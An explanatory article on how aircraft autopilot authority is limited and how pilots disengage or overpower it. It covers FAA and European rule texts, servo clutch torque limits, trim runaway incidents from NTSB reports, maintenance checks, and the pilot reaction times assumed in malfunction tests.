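# Limited autopilot authority and the pilot's power to override it

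## How an autopilot moves the controls, and what the rules require

An autopilot moves an aircraft's flight controls to follow a path the pilot has commanded, which may be a height, a heading, a rate of climb, or the radio beam that leads down to a runway. It reduces the pilots' workload and lets them fly accurately enough for airspace where aircraft may be only 1,000 feet apart vertically. On large aeroplanes, regulators use the term "flight guidance system" for the autopilot, automatic thrust control, and the flight director, which displays steering cues for the pilot to follow by hand.

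The autopilot moves the same controls as the pilot. When it fails, or when it correctly follows a setting that someone entered wrongly, the pilot has to take back control, sometimes within seconds. Aviation relies on three safeguards. Designers limit the autopilot's authority, meaning how hard, how far or how fast it can move the controls, or how much total movement it can accumulate. The pilot can disengage it at once, so that it no longer acts on the controls. The pilot can also override it by pushing or pulling against it while it is still on, without creating a new danger.

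### From sensor to elevator

According to *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), a guidance document from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a flight guidance system consists of sensors, computers, power supplies, servos and wiring, along with the panel and displays the pilots use to manage it. A servo is the motor or actuator the autopilot uses to move a control. Anything that stays mechanically connected to the flight controls when the system is not in use counts as part of them and is subject to the same rules.

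If an aeroplane is holding 10,000 feet on autopilot and sinking air carries it down to 9,950, a sensor measures the rise in outside air pressure and passes the new height to the computer. The computer subtracts this from the selected height to get an error of 50 feet. It converts the error into a small nose-up command, less an allowance for any climb that has already begun. Without that allowance, the aeroplane would tend to overshoot 10,000 feet and then oscillate around it. The computer sends the command to the pitch servo as an electrical signal.

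On a light aeroplane, the servo is commonly an electric motor that pulls on the steel cable between the control column and the elevator, the hinged surface at the back of the tail. To make the aeroplane climb, the servo raises the elevator's rear edge. The air then pushes the tail down, which raises the nose and increases the wing's lift. As the error shrinks, the computer returns the elevator to roughly its original position. Because the servo and the pilot share the cable, the column moves whenever the servo moves the elevator, and a pilot who holds the column still is pulling against the motor.

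Many large aeroplanes have a hydraulic actuator between the cable and the control surface, because the air loads on a big elevator are too great for a pilot to hold by hand. The autopilot's servo moves the actuator's input, and hydraulic pressure moves the surface. In fly-by-wire aircraft, electrical signals replace the cables and the autopilot can send its commands to the flight control computers, so there is no cable that the pilot and a servo could pull in opposite directions.

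An aeroplane's balance shifts as it burns fuel, changes speed or lowers its flaps, and the elevator may then need a steady force to keep the nose where it is. Automatic trim slowly relieves the autopilot's servo of that force by moving a small tab on the elevator or changing the angle of the whole tailplane. If the trim stops working, the servo keeps applying the force, and the flight can look normal. When the autopilot disengages, the force disappears instantly, and the FAA document warns that the aeroplane could then pitch abruptly and surprise the pilot.

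### What each safeguard protects against

Limited authority reduces the effect of an autopilot failure before the pilot reacts. In a hardover, a failure that drives a control quickly towards its limit, the pilot needs time to notice the movement, understand it and take hold of the controls. A weak or slow servo disturbs the aircraft less in that time. This protection works without a decision from the pilot, even if the disengage switch has failed.

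Disengaging the autopilot deals with situations the pilot has already recognised. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, lists reasons to disengage that include malfunctions such as runaway trim and false navigation cues, but also moderate turbulence, large-droplet icing, a momentary change of heading and the approach to landing. AOPA counts up to nine ways to disengage an autopilot, depending on the system, and values having several because the pilot can try another if one does not work.

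Safe override is meant for the pilot who moves the controls before disengaging the autopilot, or without ever disengaging it. The FAA document defines an override as an action meant to prevent, oppose or alter what the system is doing without first disengaging it. It gives the example of a collision warning, when the pilot has to climb or descend immediately and will probably pull or push the controls rapidly and forcefully. Override also matters when the disengage switch has failed and the pilot can only use force.

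Overpowering an autopilot means overriding it by applying more force than the servo can resist. Small-aircraft equipment often combines this with a disconnect switch. *Did You Know Dynon Autopilot Safety* (Dynon Avionics, 2014) describes a mandatory disconnect switch, commonly on the stick or wheel, and servos that a pilot can overpower by hand without damaging the servo or the aircraft. This is the maker's own account of its product, but it shows that the two safeguards are separate, so a builder can supply either one without the other. One set of rules allowed this for a long time.

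### The rule texts compared

Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets airworthiness rules for small aeroplanes in Part 23, large aeroplanes in Part 25 and large helicopters in Part 29. Each part acquired an autopilot section numbered 1329. The former large-aeroplane rule is the FAA's *Automatic pilot system* (1978). Its 2006 successor, *Flight guidance system*, and the helicopter rule, *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system*, are both in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code. The old small-aeroplane rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). Australia's regulator, CASA, restated one of its own requirements in *Automatic Pilot Servos, Servo-Disconnects and Overpower Forces* (2011), a bulletin that reissues a 1972 circular.

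| Text | On switching off | On acting against an engaged autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Large aeroplanes, 25.1329, 1978 | "quickly and positively disengaged by the pilots" | No requirement |
| Small aeroplanes, 23.1329, 2010 edition | "quickly and positively disengaged by the pilots", **or** | "sufficiently overpowered by one pilot" |
| Australian bulletin, 2011 | Pilots can disengage "quickly and positively", **or** | One pilot can overpower it "sufficiently to control the aeroplane" |
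| Large helicopters, 29.1329, current | "a means to disengage the system" for each pilot, **and** | "overpowered by one pilot" |
| Large aeroplanes, 25.1329, current | "Quick disengagement controls" for each pilot, **and** | No "potential hazard when the flightcrew applies an override force" |

The small-aeroplane rule let a manufacturer rely on the pilot either disengaging the autopilot or overpowering it. It required a quick-release button on the control wheel or stick only if the manufacturer relied on disengagement. A manufacturer who relied on overpowering could satisfy that paragraph of the rule without the button, as long as the pilot could overcome the autopilot by force.

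Helicopter pilots must be able both to overpower the autopilot and to disengage it. An earlier wording of that rule, preserved in LegalFix's *Automatic pilot system*, an online copy of the regulations, described a system that one pilot could "sufficiently" overpower and each pilot could "readily and positively" disengage. The current text, last amended in February 2023, omits those adverbs and adds that each pilot must have a means to disengage either the whole system or any malfunctioning component of it.

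The current large-aeroplane rule also imposes two duties, but the second differs in kind from the helicopter one. To "overpower" an autopilot, the pilot must succeed in moving the controls against it. The eCFR text for large aeroplanes does not use that word and requires only that an attempt to override the autopilot should not be hazardous. An autopilot that switches itself off under a firm push can meet this requirement without the pilot ever having to overcome the servo. The same rule comes closer to an overpowering requirement for the thrust levers, which the crew must be able to move "without requiring excessive force" while automatic thrust is engaged.

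None of these rules limits the autopilot's authority by setting a maximum servo force. Both versions of 25.1329 instead prohibit the system from producing hazardous loads on the aeroplane or hazardous deviations from its path, even in a malfunction, assuming that the pilot begins to correct "within a reasonable period of time". The two other US rules contain nearly the same sentence, and the one for small aeroplanes added that no single malfunction may send a hardover signal to more than one control axis. Limiting the servo is a common way to prevent hazardous loads and deviations, and how tight the limit has to be depends on how long a reasonable period is.

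The 2006 rule also regulates autopilot disengagement, which the earlier rule hardly addressed. It defines a transient as a disturbance of the controls or flight path that is not explained by the crew's inputs or the environment. In normal conditions, disengagement may cause no more than a minor transient, which may slightly increase the crew's workload or cause passengers some physical discomfort. In rare or abnormal conditions, it may cause no more than a significant transient, which may involve non-fatal injuries but must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength to recover from. Under 25.1309, the general rule on system safety, the manufacturer must also assess beforehand what would happen if the disengage command failed.

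### Why the large-aeroplane rule changed

In August 1997 the FAA assigned the old rule to a working group of regulators and industry members. The group sent its report to the agency in April 2002, and the FAA's file on the work, *Automatic Flight Control and Guidance System* (1997), includes it. Three complaints recur in the report.

The European and US rules of the time contained the same sentence about quick and positive disengagement. The European rule also required a warning whenever the autopilot disengaged, which the US rule did not, and the European and US guidance differed considerably. Manufacturers typically certified to whichever requirement was stricter.

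Autopilot technology had also changed since the US guidance was written in 1968. Simple, dedicated autopilots had given way to digital systems with many modes, some of which change automatically, and regulators had been filling the gaps in the guidance with issue papers and interim policies.

In 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after the crew and the autopilot took conflicting actions. *Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), a rule proposal from the European Union's regulator, EASA, recounts that an FAA human factors team began a study because of the crash and reported in 1996 that the problem was not confined to one type of aeroplane, manufacturer, operator or region. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, separately recommended that new autopilots should not upset the aircraft when a pilot moves the controls by hand.

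The FAA working group listed seven accidents and four incidents, from 1985 to 1999, in which its new rule and guidance might have helped. It called this assessment very subjective and would not claim that any of them would have been avoided. That caution seems right, since each had several causes. People had died after crews overrode an engaged autopilot, but the group advised against a total ban on overriding because in some failures it might be the crew's last means of regaining control. The rule therefore makes overriding safe instead of banning it.

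Harmonisation left one small difference between the American rule and the proposed European one. Under the group's draft, the autopilot must not create an "unsafe condition" when an override force is applied. EASA kthose words in its 2006 proposal for CS 25.1329, which belongs to CS-25, the European counterpart of Part 25. The FAA's final text, in force from May 2006, uses "potential hazard" instead. Read literally, the American wording is stricter, because a hazard can be potential well before a condition is unsafe. The proposed European paragraph on disengagement controls matches the American one word for word.

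### Small aeroplanes since 2017

Section 23.1329 is no longer in the code. The section list in CustomsMobile's *Airworthiness Standards*, another online copy of the code, jumps from the older rules on cockpit recorders and maintenance instructions to a new series that begins at 23.2000. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) made the change, which took effect in 2017 and replaced much prescriptive detail with broad statements of the required performance. When EASA objected that a draft section on engine air intakes read like a means of compliance, the FAA replied that the section set a high-level requirement and that applicants could develop various methods of meeting it.

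Standards from ASTM International, a private standards body, now contain much of the detail. Its standard for small-aircraft systems covers automatic flight controls, as AIN reported in *ASTM Revises GA Aircraft Systems Equipment Standard* (2022). According to ASTM's summary, a second standard, on flight controls, refers to guidance on installing automatic flight guidance and control systems in Part 23 aeroplanes. The FAA accepts the flight-controls standard without changes in *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), though it intends the listed standards for traditional aeroplanes, not novel designs.

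The old choice between disengaging the autopilot and overpowering it probably survives in substance under the new Part 23. The FAA (2025) describes the new Part 23 as resting on the safety requirements of the old one, except on loss of control and icing, where it raised the level of safety. But the old sentence no longer has the force of a regulation.

### What an advisory circular is

A rule such as 25.1329 sets out what an aeroplane must achieve but seldom how to show that it does, so the FAA publishes advisory circulars that explain how. For decades, the circular for autopilots on large aeroplanes was *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1968). A new version replaced it in July 2006, two months after the new rule took effect. The FAA lists the current version, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), as active.

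The circular describes itself as "neither mandatory nor regulatory". It sets out one acceptable way of complying with the rule, and a manufacturer may propose another. It uses "must" for what the regulation requires and "should" for what the circular advises. Even if a manufacturer follows the advice, the FAA may ask for more evidence or a changed design if it comes to believe that the circular's method would not achieve compliance in that case.

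According to the circular, some aircraft types have used 25 pounds of force on the column or wheel as the level at which the autopilot should switch itself off. Section 25.1329 does not contain that figure, and an aeroplane with a different one can be legal.

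## Limiting what the servo can do

The four measures of an autopilot's authority are force, travel, rate and accumulated movement. For a servo that turns a drum, the equivalent of force is torque, the force multiplied by its distance from the axis. Accumulated movement is the sum of many small movements in one direction.

Limiting one measure does not limit the others. A servo that a pilot could stop with one finger can still run a control to its end stop if nobody is holding it. A servo that can move a control through only a tenth of its travel may do so with more force than any pilot could resist.

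### A coupling that gives way

On light aeroplanes, torque is usually limited by a slip clutch, which connects the servo to the control and slips above a set torque. *The State of the Art of General Aviation Autopilots* (See and Levy, 1980), a study for NASA, describes a typical installation. An electric motor turns a small gear, the pinion. When the pilot engages the autopilot, an electromagnet swings the motor and pinion into contact with the clutch, which turns a capstan, a drum with a short cable wrapped around it. Clamps fix both ends of this cable to the main control cable, so the turning capstan pulls the elevator up or down. If the electrical power fails, a spring swings the pinion away from the clutch.

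Inside the clutch, a nut or screw presses friction surfaces together so that they turn together up to a set torque. If the pilot pulls harder than that, the surfaces slip and the capstan moves with the pilot's controls, whatever the motor is doing. The clutch needs no sensor or power, and it works even if a failure goes undetected. But it keeps transmitting roughly its set torque while it slips, so the pilot has to keep pulling until the autopilot is off.

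See and Levy reported output torques of 50 to 150 inch-pounds for the servos that move the main controls. (One inch-pound is the torque of a one-pound force acting one inch from the axis.) Trim servos produced about 20 to 70 inch-pounds and had to be able to sustain that torque indefinitely. Some servos limited torque electrically. A motor's torque rises with its current, so capping the current also caps the torque.

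The equipment maker Garmin combines the two methods. According to Garmin's *Flight Control*, the motor's control electronics limit its speed and torque, and slip clutches in the mounts and gearboxes let the pilot override it in an emergency. A Garmin guide to the G3X, a cockpit display system for light aircraft, describes electronic slip clutches whose torque the installer sets. The guide adds that other makers' autopilots may not let the pilot override the servos. An electronic limit depends on circuits that can fail, and this problem is more complicated when software computes the limit.

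### Travel and speed

A servo whose capstan pulls on the control cable is a parallel servo. It moves the pilot's control along with the surface and can usually drive both through their full travel. The pilot can see and feel what it is doing, and can stop it by holding the control with more force than the clutch transmits.

A series servo sits within the linkage between the pilot's control and the control surface, and makes that linkage slightly longer or shorter. The surface moves by the sum of the pilot's input and the servo's, but the servo doesn't move the pilot's control. The pilot therefore can't stop the servo by holding the control still, so designers limit the servo's travel, for example by giving it a short stroke between fixed stops.

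Helicopter stability systems make small, rapid corrections, and they commonly use series servos so that the pilot doesn't feel these corrections through the stick. *Combined series and parallel servo control for aircraft*, a US patent, limits the series servo to about ±10% of the total control motion, so that the pilot keeps manual control even if the servo fails at full extension. Woodward, which makes such actuators, also gives ±10% as typical. If the control has 50 units of travel on each side of centre and the servo fails 10 units forward, the pilot can cancel the error by moving the stick 10 units back, which leaves 40 of the usual 50 units of rearward movement.

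A tenth of the travel is too little for a lasting change, such as accelerating from a hover to cruising speed. Many helicopters therefore add a slow parallel servo, which moves the stick to a new position and lets the series servo return to the middle of its stroke. Fenton, Rawnsley and colleagues describe this arrangement on the EH101 helicopter, which has fast series actuators with limited authority and slow parallel actuators with full authority.

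The U.S. Navy training manual *Aviation Electrician's Mate 3&2* describes a similar system whose parallel part can drive the controls through 100% of their travel, but at no more than 10% per second. At that rate, a three-second runaway moves a control by 30% of its travel, and a control starting at the centre takes five seconds to reach a stop. The pilot can override both parts of the system by using the controls normally.

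The Robinson R66, a light helicopter, uses parallel servos even for stability. The servomotors connect to the bottom of the cyclic, the stick that tilts the rotor (Robinson Helicopter, 2023). The pilot feels their corrections as a light force towards the centre and can override them by applying a few pounds to the stick, without disengaging the system. The low force limits what these servos can do, as a short stroke limits a series servo.

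Rate limits are usually built into the control electronics. The Garmin G3X guide gives a general limit on servo speed and a separate limit of 6 degrees per second on yaw damper commands. The yaw damper uses the rudder to stop the tail swinging from side to side.

### Movement that accumulates

A rate limit gives the pilot time to respond, but the control keeps moving for as long as the servo runs. This matters most for automatic trim, which is slow but can move the trim tab or tailplane through its whole range. A trim tab also stays where the servo left it after the autopilot disconnects.

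The pitch servo can hide a trim runaway, just as it can hide a trim that has stopped working. See and Levy add that if the load then overcomes the pitch servo's clutch, the aeroplane may pitch violently with the autopilot still on. A slower trim servo takes longer to create a dangerous imbalance, but it leaves the pitch servo carrying a load whenever the aeroplane changes attitude.

Some manufacturers limited the trim speed and accepted poorer performance. Others added a monitor that warns the pilot when the trim moves without a command, fails to move when commanded, or moves in the wrong direction. The warning can come long before any violent manoeuvre, so the trim motor can be faster.

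In November 2021, the trim ran away on a Beech F33A Bonanza, a single-engined light aeroplane, in Ohio. It moved nose-down as soon as the pilot engaged the autopilot, according to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The aircraft's Garmin pitch servo normally measures the torque it applies, and the trim servo runs to reduce that torque. The NTSB found that the pitch servo had failed internally, with damage in the circuit that monitors torque.

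The pilot pressed the disconnect switch and heard the alert, but the aeroplane's attitude did not change. He reduced power, disconnected the autopilot again at the panel, opened its circuit breaker, and finally used the manual trim wheel to level the nose. He was alone on board and unhurt.

In ground tests, investigators saw the same autopilot run the trim all the way to its stop. Garmin told them that in flight, a monitor would detect the failure and disconnect the autopilot after the trim had run for five seconds. This time limit also limits the total trim movement, and together with the trim speed it determines how far out of trim the aeroplane can be when the pilot regains control. Garmin later issued a software update, and in October 2023 the FAA proposed making it mandatory.

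### Choosing the torque

An autopilot can't work properly if a servo's clutch slips too easily. A service report in the magazine Aviation Safety describes a Beech King Air 300LW whose autopilot made momentary uncommanded pitch inputs at about 23,000 feet and again at 4,000. Mechanics found the elevator trim servo's clutch out of tolerance and slipping. If a clutch is too tight, a failed servo can do more harm before the pilot reacts, and the pilot has to pull harder to overcome it.

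The Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of national regulators that preceded EASA, issued older European guidance for large aeroplanes. Their *ACJ 25.1329 Automatic-pilot System* uses the fact that every clutch setting has a tolerance. Cessna's *Avionic Installations Service Parts Manual*, for example, specifies an elevator clutch torque of 20 ± 2 inch-pounds for the T303, a light twin, so one aeroplane may leave the workshop at 18 and another at 22.

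Under the ACJ, the manufacturer tests the autopilot at both ends of the servo-force tolerance. With the force at the lower limit, test pilots check that the autopilot can still control the aeroplane adequately. With the force at the upper limit, they simulate failures, wait a set time, and check that the aeroplane suffers no dangerous loads or deviations from its path. They also load the aeroplane to make each test as severe as possible. The two tests cover the whole tolerance because an autopilot that flies well with its weakest permitted servo should also fly well with a stronger one, and a failure that is safe at the highest force should be safe at a lower one.

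The FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval (Non-Transport)* (1965), a circular for small aeroplanes, describes the same method and sets the two limits in terms of servo stall force, the force at which the servo can no longer move the control.

The aeroplane's structure also limits how strong the servo can be. The small-aeroplane rules in the Code of Federal Regulations require designers to use the autopilot's effort as a design load if it alone can load the control surfaces more than a human pilot can. For an elevator moved by a control wheel, those rules put the pilot force between 100 and 200 lb on aeroplanes of up to 5,000 lb. A servo that gives way at a few tens of pounds is therefore unlikely to determine how strong the structure must be.

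The *Pro Pilot User Manual* from Trio Avionics, which makes autopilots for light aircraft, gives another reason to keep the pitch clutch weak. The clutch setting limits how much out-of-trim force the servo can hold, which in turn limits the jolt when the pilot disconnects the servo. Trio recommends initially setting the clutch to slip under a push of about 2 lb on the stick. The pilot then flies slowly with altitude hold engaged and slightly mistrims the aeroplane. If the display shows no clutch-slip message after 15 seconds, the pilot disconnects the servo while keeping hold of the stick.

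If the aeroplane pitches too far at that moment, the clutch is too tight. The pilot repeats the test at increasing speeds, because some light designs are so sensitive in pitch that an abrupt release could damage the structure.

### How hard a pilot may have to pull

The ACJ also limits the force that the pilot needs to overpower a servo. The limits are 50 lb in pitch, 30 lb in roll (at the rim of the control wheel) and 150 lb in yaw (at the rudder pedals). They are for forces applied briefly, and they include both the servo's force and the airload, which is the force of the air on the control surface. They apply in every configuration and attitude that the manufacturer demonstrates, up to the maximum speed for which it seeks approval.

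Regulators agreed on the limits but differed on which aeroplanes had to meet them. The main ACJ text applied them only if the control wheel had no emergency quick-disconnect button. The FAA's *Automatic Pilot System Approval* (1968) applied them only to large aeroplanes that lacked the button and had a certification basis from before 12 August 1957. The United Kingdom's variant of the ACJ required that pilots be able to overpower the autopilot within these limits in every case, and so did the FAA's 1965 circular for small aeroplanes.

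Service reports lend some support to the British position. Flying's *Cracks And Malfunctions* describes an aircraft on autopilot that suddenly began descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The disconnect button did not work, so the pilot overpowered the autopilot to regain control. The autopilot stayed on even after he pulled its circuit breaker, and disconnected only when he cycled the breaker again. Mechanics found water near the pitch servo. In Flying's *Autopilot Servos*, the pilot of a Cessna 172 freed stuck elevator and aileron servos by force. These reports cannot be used to estimate how often disconnects fail, but in both cases the pilot needed to be able to overpower the servos.

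For comparison, section 25.143, the general rule on the control of large aeroplanes, sets the maximum forces that a pilot may have to apply in handling tests. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) and EASA's *CS 25.143 General* give the same figures in pounds.

| Force at the pilot's controls, in pounds | Pitch | Roll | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Aviation Authorities, overpowering an autopilot | 50 | 30 | 150 |
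| 25.143, short term, two hands available | 75 | 50 | 150 |
| 25.143, short term, one hand available | 50 | 25 | 150 |
| 25.143, long term | 10 | 5 | 20 |

The autopilot limits match the one-handed figures in pitch and yaw and exceed them by 5 lb in roll. One-handed figures are a sensible basis because a pilot overriding the autopilot may need the other hand for the throttles or a switch.

The long-term figures are far lower, because a pilot who can pull 50 lb for a few seconds cannot keep doing so until landing. The FAA's 1965 circular therefore applied its 50, 30 and 150 lb limits only to the initial overpowering. If a small aeroplane had no disconnect, prolonged forces also had to stay within a separate table, for which the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives the same 10, 5 and 20 lb. So a manufacturer who relied on overpowering alone, as the old small-aeroplane rule allowed, needed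 a much weaker servo than one who fitted a disconnect.

The autopilot rule for large aeroplanes now also uses the force table. Under the 2006 text of the FAA's *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329*, recovery from a significant transient must not require more force than Sec. 25.143 allows.

### From clutch torque to the control wheel

Workshop manuals commonly give clutch settings as torques at the capstan, whereas the limits apply to the force in the pilot's hands. Dividing the torque by the capstan's radius gives the pull on the control cable. The linkage then changes this force in proportion to how far the cable moves for each inch that the wheel moves:

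force at the wheel = (clutch torque ÷ capstan radius) × (cable movement ÷ wheel movement)

The Cessna T303's elevator clutch slips at 22 inch-pounds at the top of its tolerance. Suppose the capstan has a radius of 1 inch and the cable moves half an inch for each inch of wheel movement (assumed values, not Cessna's). The clutch then pulls the cable with 22 lb of force, which the pilot feels as 11 lb at the wheel, ignoring friction.

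Suppose also that the trim has run nose-down, so that the pilot would have to pull 25 lb to hold the nose level even with the autopilot off. If the failed servo is also pushing nose-down, the pilot has to pull 11 + 25 = 36 lb. This is within the 50 lb limit but well above the 10 lb that 25.143 allows in the long term, so the pilot still has to disengage the autopilot and correct the trim.

Airloads increase roughly with the square of the airspeed. If holding the nose level takes 25 lb at 120 knots, the same trim position would require about 50 lb at 170 knots, or 61 lb with the clutch force added. Loosening the clutch would not bring the total below the limit, because the airload alone reaches it. The designer would have to restrict how far or how fast the trim can run.

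The clutch matters more when the servo is strong. Without a clutch, a servo with an output of 150 inch-pounds, the top of See and Levy's range, would put 75 lb on the wheel through the same capstan and linkage, not counting airload.

### The Beech Baron at Fayetteville

In June 2019 a Beech E55 Baron, a light twin, took off at night from Fayetteville, North Carolina. About two minutes after receiving take-off clearance, the pilot told the controller he wanted to return and mentioned an "awful lot of control wheel weight". Shortly afterwards he reported the aeroplane was "really wanting to pitch down bad". It crashed into a house, killing him and one resident and seriously injuring another.

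When investigators tested the pitch servo, its clutch did not slip until the force reached 45 lb, well above the specified setting of 13 ± 2 lb. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the crash, someone had overtightened the nut that sets the clutch during earlier maintenance. The factory paints a stripe across the nut and the washer beneath it, and the two halves were about three-quarters of a turn out of line. The pin that locks the nut appeared to be new. An invoice from December 2017 recorded work on the pitch trim motor, but the servo's manufacturer said that work did not require removing the nut.

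The NTSB report does not specify where on the control run the 45 lb applied, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 50 lb limit at the wheel. The ratio of actual to specified force is more informative. The clutch needed almost three and a half times its specified force, and in the worked example the same ratio would raise a nominal 20 inch-pound clutch to about 69 inch-pounds, or 35 lb at the wheel. Adding the 25 lb airload, the pilot would have to pull 60 lb.

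The ACJ asks manufacturers to guard against this hazard. Its example is a torque clutch with an adjustment range so wide that a wrong setting could be catastrophic. The Baron, a small aeroplane, is outside the scope of that guidance, but less than one turn of the nut put its clutch far out of tolerance.

The NTSB said the probable cause was the pilot's failure to disengage an uncommanded nose-down input. It listed improper maintenance of the "pitch trim servo" as a contributing factor because this would have prevented him from physically overriding the pitch servo. But tests showed that the trim servo was within its design parameters and that the tight clutch was on the pitch servo.

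The autopilot's part in the crash is also in some doubt. The investigators could not determine whether the pilot was using it, and the maintenance facility had told him that it would not engage because of a fault in the attitude sensing system. The elevator trim was fully nose-down, which would have made the wheel heavy regardless of the clutch setting.

The pilot may not have been able to disengage the autopilot fully. On the test bench, the pitch servo's electromagnet stayed engaged after the power went off until someone spun or bumped the clutch. If it also stuck in flight, the switches and circuit breakers listed in the aeroplane's handbook would have stopped the motor but could have left it connected to the elevator cable. The pilot would then have had to make the clutch slip to move the elevator. The NTSB report does not establish whether the electromagnet was already sticking before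 the crash.

### Finding a tight clutch before flight

A pilot might not notice an overtightened clutch until trying to overpower the servo, because the autopilot has all the force it needs in normal flight. Australia's regulator, CASA, warns that servos can deteriorate until their safety mechanisms no longer work, often for lack of lubrication, and that servos that look alike can have very different overpower forces. After replacing a servo, a mechanic should check that it moves the control surface in the correct direction without binding, that it disconnects positively, and that its force is within the specified limits.

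The most direct check is to measure the torque at which the clutch slips. For the T303's yaw damper, Cessna instructs the mechanic to remove the actuator from its mount, lock the gear shaft and attach a torque meter with the correct adapter. The clutch should slip at 35 ± 5 inch-pounds. If it slips outside that range, the mechanic removes the seal cap and safety wire, turns the adjusting screw, and then wires and caps it again.

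To pass its test, the T303's electric trim clutch must lift a 14 lb weight to the full-up position but slip at 22 lb. If it slips before lifting the 14 lb, the manual prohibits readjusting it, and the mechanic must instead look for excessive friction in the hinges, cables, chains and pulleys. Tightening the clutch would hide the friction and leave the pilot with a stronger servo to overcome. If the clutch does not slip at 22 lb, the mechanic runs the trim tab to each end of its travel, lets the clutch slip there for 30 seconds, and repeats the test.

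Diamond Aircraft's *DA 42 NG AMM* (2018), the maintenance manual for another light twin, describes a check that needs no torque meter. With the aeroplane on jacks, the mechanic engages the pitch servo, commands zero speed, and pushes the stick forward and back through its range. The stick should move with some resistance while a screen shows the motor standing still, which confirms that the clutch is slipping. The mechanic then disengages the servo, checks that the stick moves freely, and repeats the procedure for the other axes, including trim.

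This last step could expose an electromagnet that failed to release, as the Baron's did on the bench. But a mechanic judges "some resistance" by feel and could pass a clutch well out of tolerance. A spring scale on the stick, which Trio recommends for its initial setting, would give a number to compare with the specification.

The clutch also has to be the part that slips. In its instructions for the Century 4000 autopilot, Century Flight Systems tells mechanics to check that when someone overpowers the trim servo, the clutch slips and the cable does not slip on the capstan. A slipping cable could feel much the same through the controls, but its grip would depend on tension and wear.

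Pilots can make a simpler check before flight. Under the U.S. Army test-flight manual *TM 1-1510-224-MTF*, the pilot holds the control wheel at mid-travel, engages the autopilot, then slowly overpowers the rudder pedals, and the wheel in both directions. The autopilot should stay engaged throughout, whereas those on some large aeroplanes disconnect at about 25 lb of force.

A pilot who does this check regularly learns how much force the controls normally need and would probably notice if it tripled. But a parked aeroplane has almost no airload on its elevator, so the check covers only the servo's share of the 50 lb.

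## The time a pilot needs to notice and react

A weak or slow servo keeps an aircraft safe only if the pilot acts before a failure has gone too far. To a first approximation:

excursion = rate of movement × time before correction

If a failed autopilot rolls an aeroplane at 5 degrees per second, the aeroplane banks 20 degrees if the pilot stops the roll after 4 seconds and 60 degrees if the pilot takes 12. The FAA's rule for large aeroplanes doesn't define a "reasonable" time in seconds, so the figures come from the advisory circulars.

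A slow reaction affects height more severely than bank, because a pitch failure makes the aeroplane accelerate downwards and the height loss grows with the square of the time. Suppose a failure instantly halves the wing's lift. The aeroplane then accelerates downwards at about 16 feet per second every second, half the acceleration of gravity. After 2 seconds it has dropped 32 feet and is sinking at 32 feet per second. If the pilot then pulls up with the same acceleration, stopping the descent takes another 2 seconds and another 32 feet, so the total loss is 64 feet. If the pilot waits 4 seconds instead of 2, the total is about 258 feet.

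### A malfunction test, step by step

The FAA's current circular for large aeroplanes divides a malfunction test into four parts: inserting the failure, recognising it, reacting to it and recovering from it.

The manufacturer's safety assessment identifies the failures whose effects a pilot needs to judge. The test team then simulates them at the weight, balance, flap setting, altitude, speed and thrust that make the result worst. If a single fault could affect two axes at once, or drive the automatic trim as well, the simulated failure includes both. Under the ACJ, the older European guidance, the pilot may know the purpose of the flight but not when the failure is coming, and must recognise it from the aeroplane's motion, the movement of the controls or a warning.

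The recognition point is the moment when a pilot who cannot see outside would realise that action is needed. In a hardover, the cue may be a sudden change in the pilot's apparent weight, an excessive bank angle or an alert. Movement of the control column or wheel is not a sufficient cue on its own. The FAA does not normally accept a recognition time of less than 1 second, and a manufacturer who claims less may have to run extra tests to justify it. Under the ACJ, the recognition point should be set for a pilot in ordinary service, not a test pilot on a trial flight.

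A slowover gives no jolt, so the pilot has to notice on the instruments that the aeroplane is leaving its path. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on how large a deviation the pilot would notice. On an approach along a radio beam, the FAA considers one dot on the deviation scale reasonable in a strong wind gradient, while less than half a dot may be enough in smooth air. In cruise, the altitude alert can reveal a climb or descent, but the FAA says a sideways drift may go unrecognised "for a significant period of time" unless it sets off a bank-angle alert.

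After the recognition point, the test pilot deliberately waits for a time that depends on how closely a pilot would be watching in that phase of flight.

| Phase of flight | Delay between recognition and recovery |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 seconds |
| Manoeuvring flight, such as turns | 1 second |
| Approach | 1 second |
| Last part of the landing, for example below 80 feet | None |
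| Steering by hand through the autopilot | None |

A hardover therefore lasts at least 4 seconds in cruise, and at least 2 seconds on approach, before the pilot responds.

The pilot may recover by disengaging the autopilot or overpowering it. The aeroplane must return to a normal attitude without dangerous manoeuvres or control forces above those in section 25.143. In tests that measure height loss, the pilot should pull up with no more than about half a g (half the force of gravity) beyond normal. A harder pull would reduce the measured loss, but few pilots would pull that hard on a routine flight.

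A faulty autopilot can also move a control rapidly back and forth. To test for these oscillatory failures under the ACJ, engineers feed the servo a signal strong enough to drive its amplifier to the limit, over a range of frequencies, and check that the structure can withstand the peak loads. The test does not include a pilot delay.

### What counts as a pass

The ACJ sets these limits on a simulated failure in climb, cruise or descent, including the recovery from it:

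- The aeroplane must not bank more than 60 degrees en route, or more than 30 degrees on final approach.
- The acceleration that the occupants feel must stay between 0 and 2 g, which means between weightlessness and twice their normal weight.
- The aeroplane must not stall or exceed its maximum demonstrated lift.
- Its speed must not go more than halfway from the maximum operating speed to the highest speed demonstrated in flight tests.
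- No part of the structure may carry more than its proof strength, and the handling must not become dangerous.

The FAA's 1968 circular had the same range of 0 to 2 g, but a manufacturer could exceed it after showing by analysis and flight measurement that the loads stayed within structural limits. The current circular keeps 60 degrees as the limit for failures that begin in a turn.

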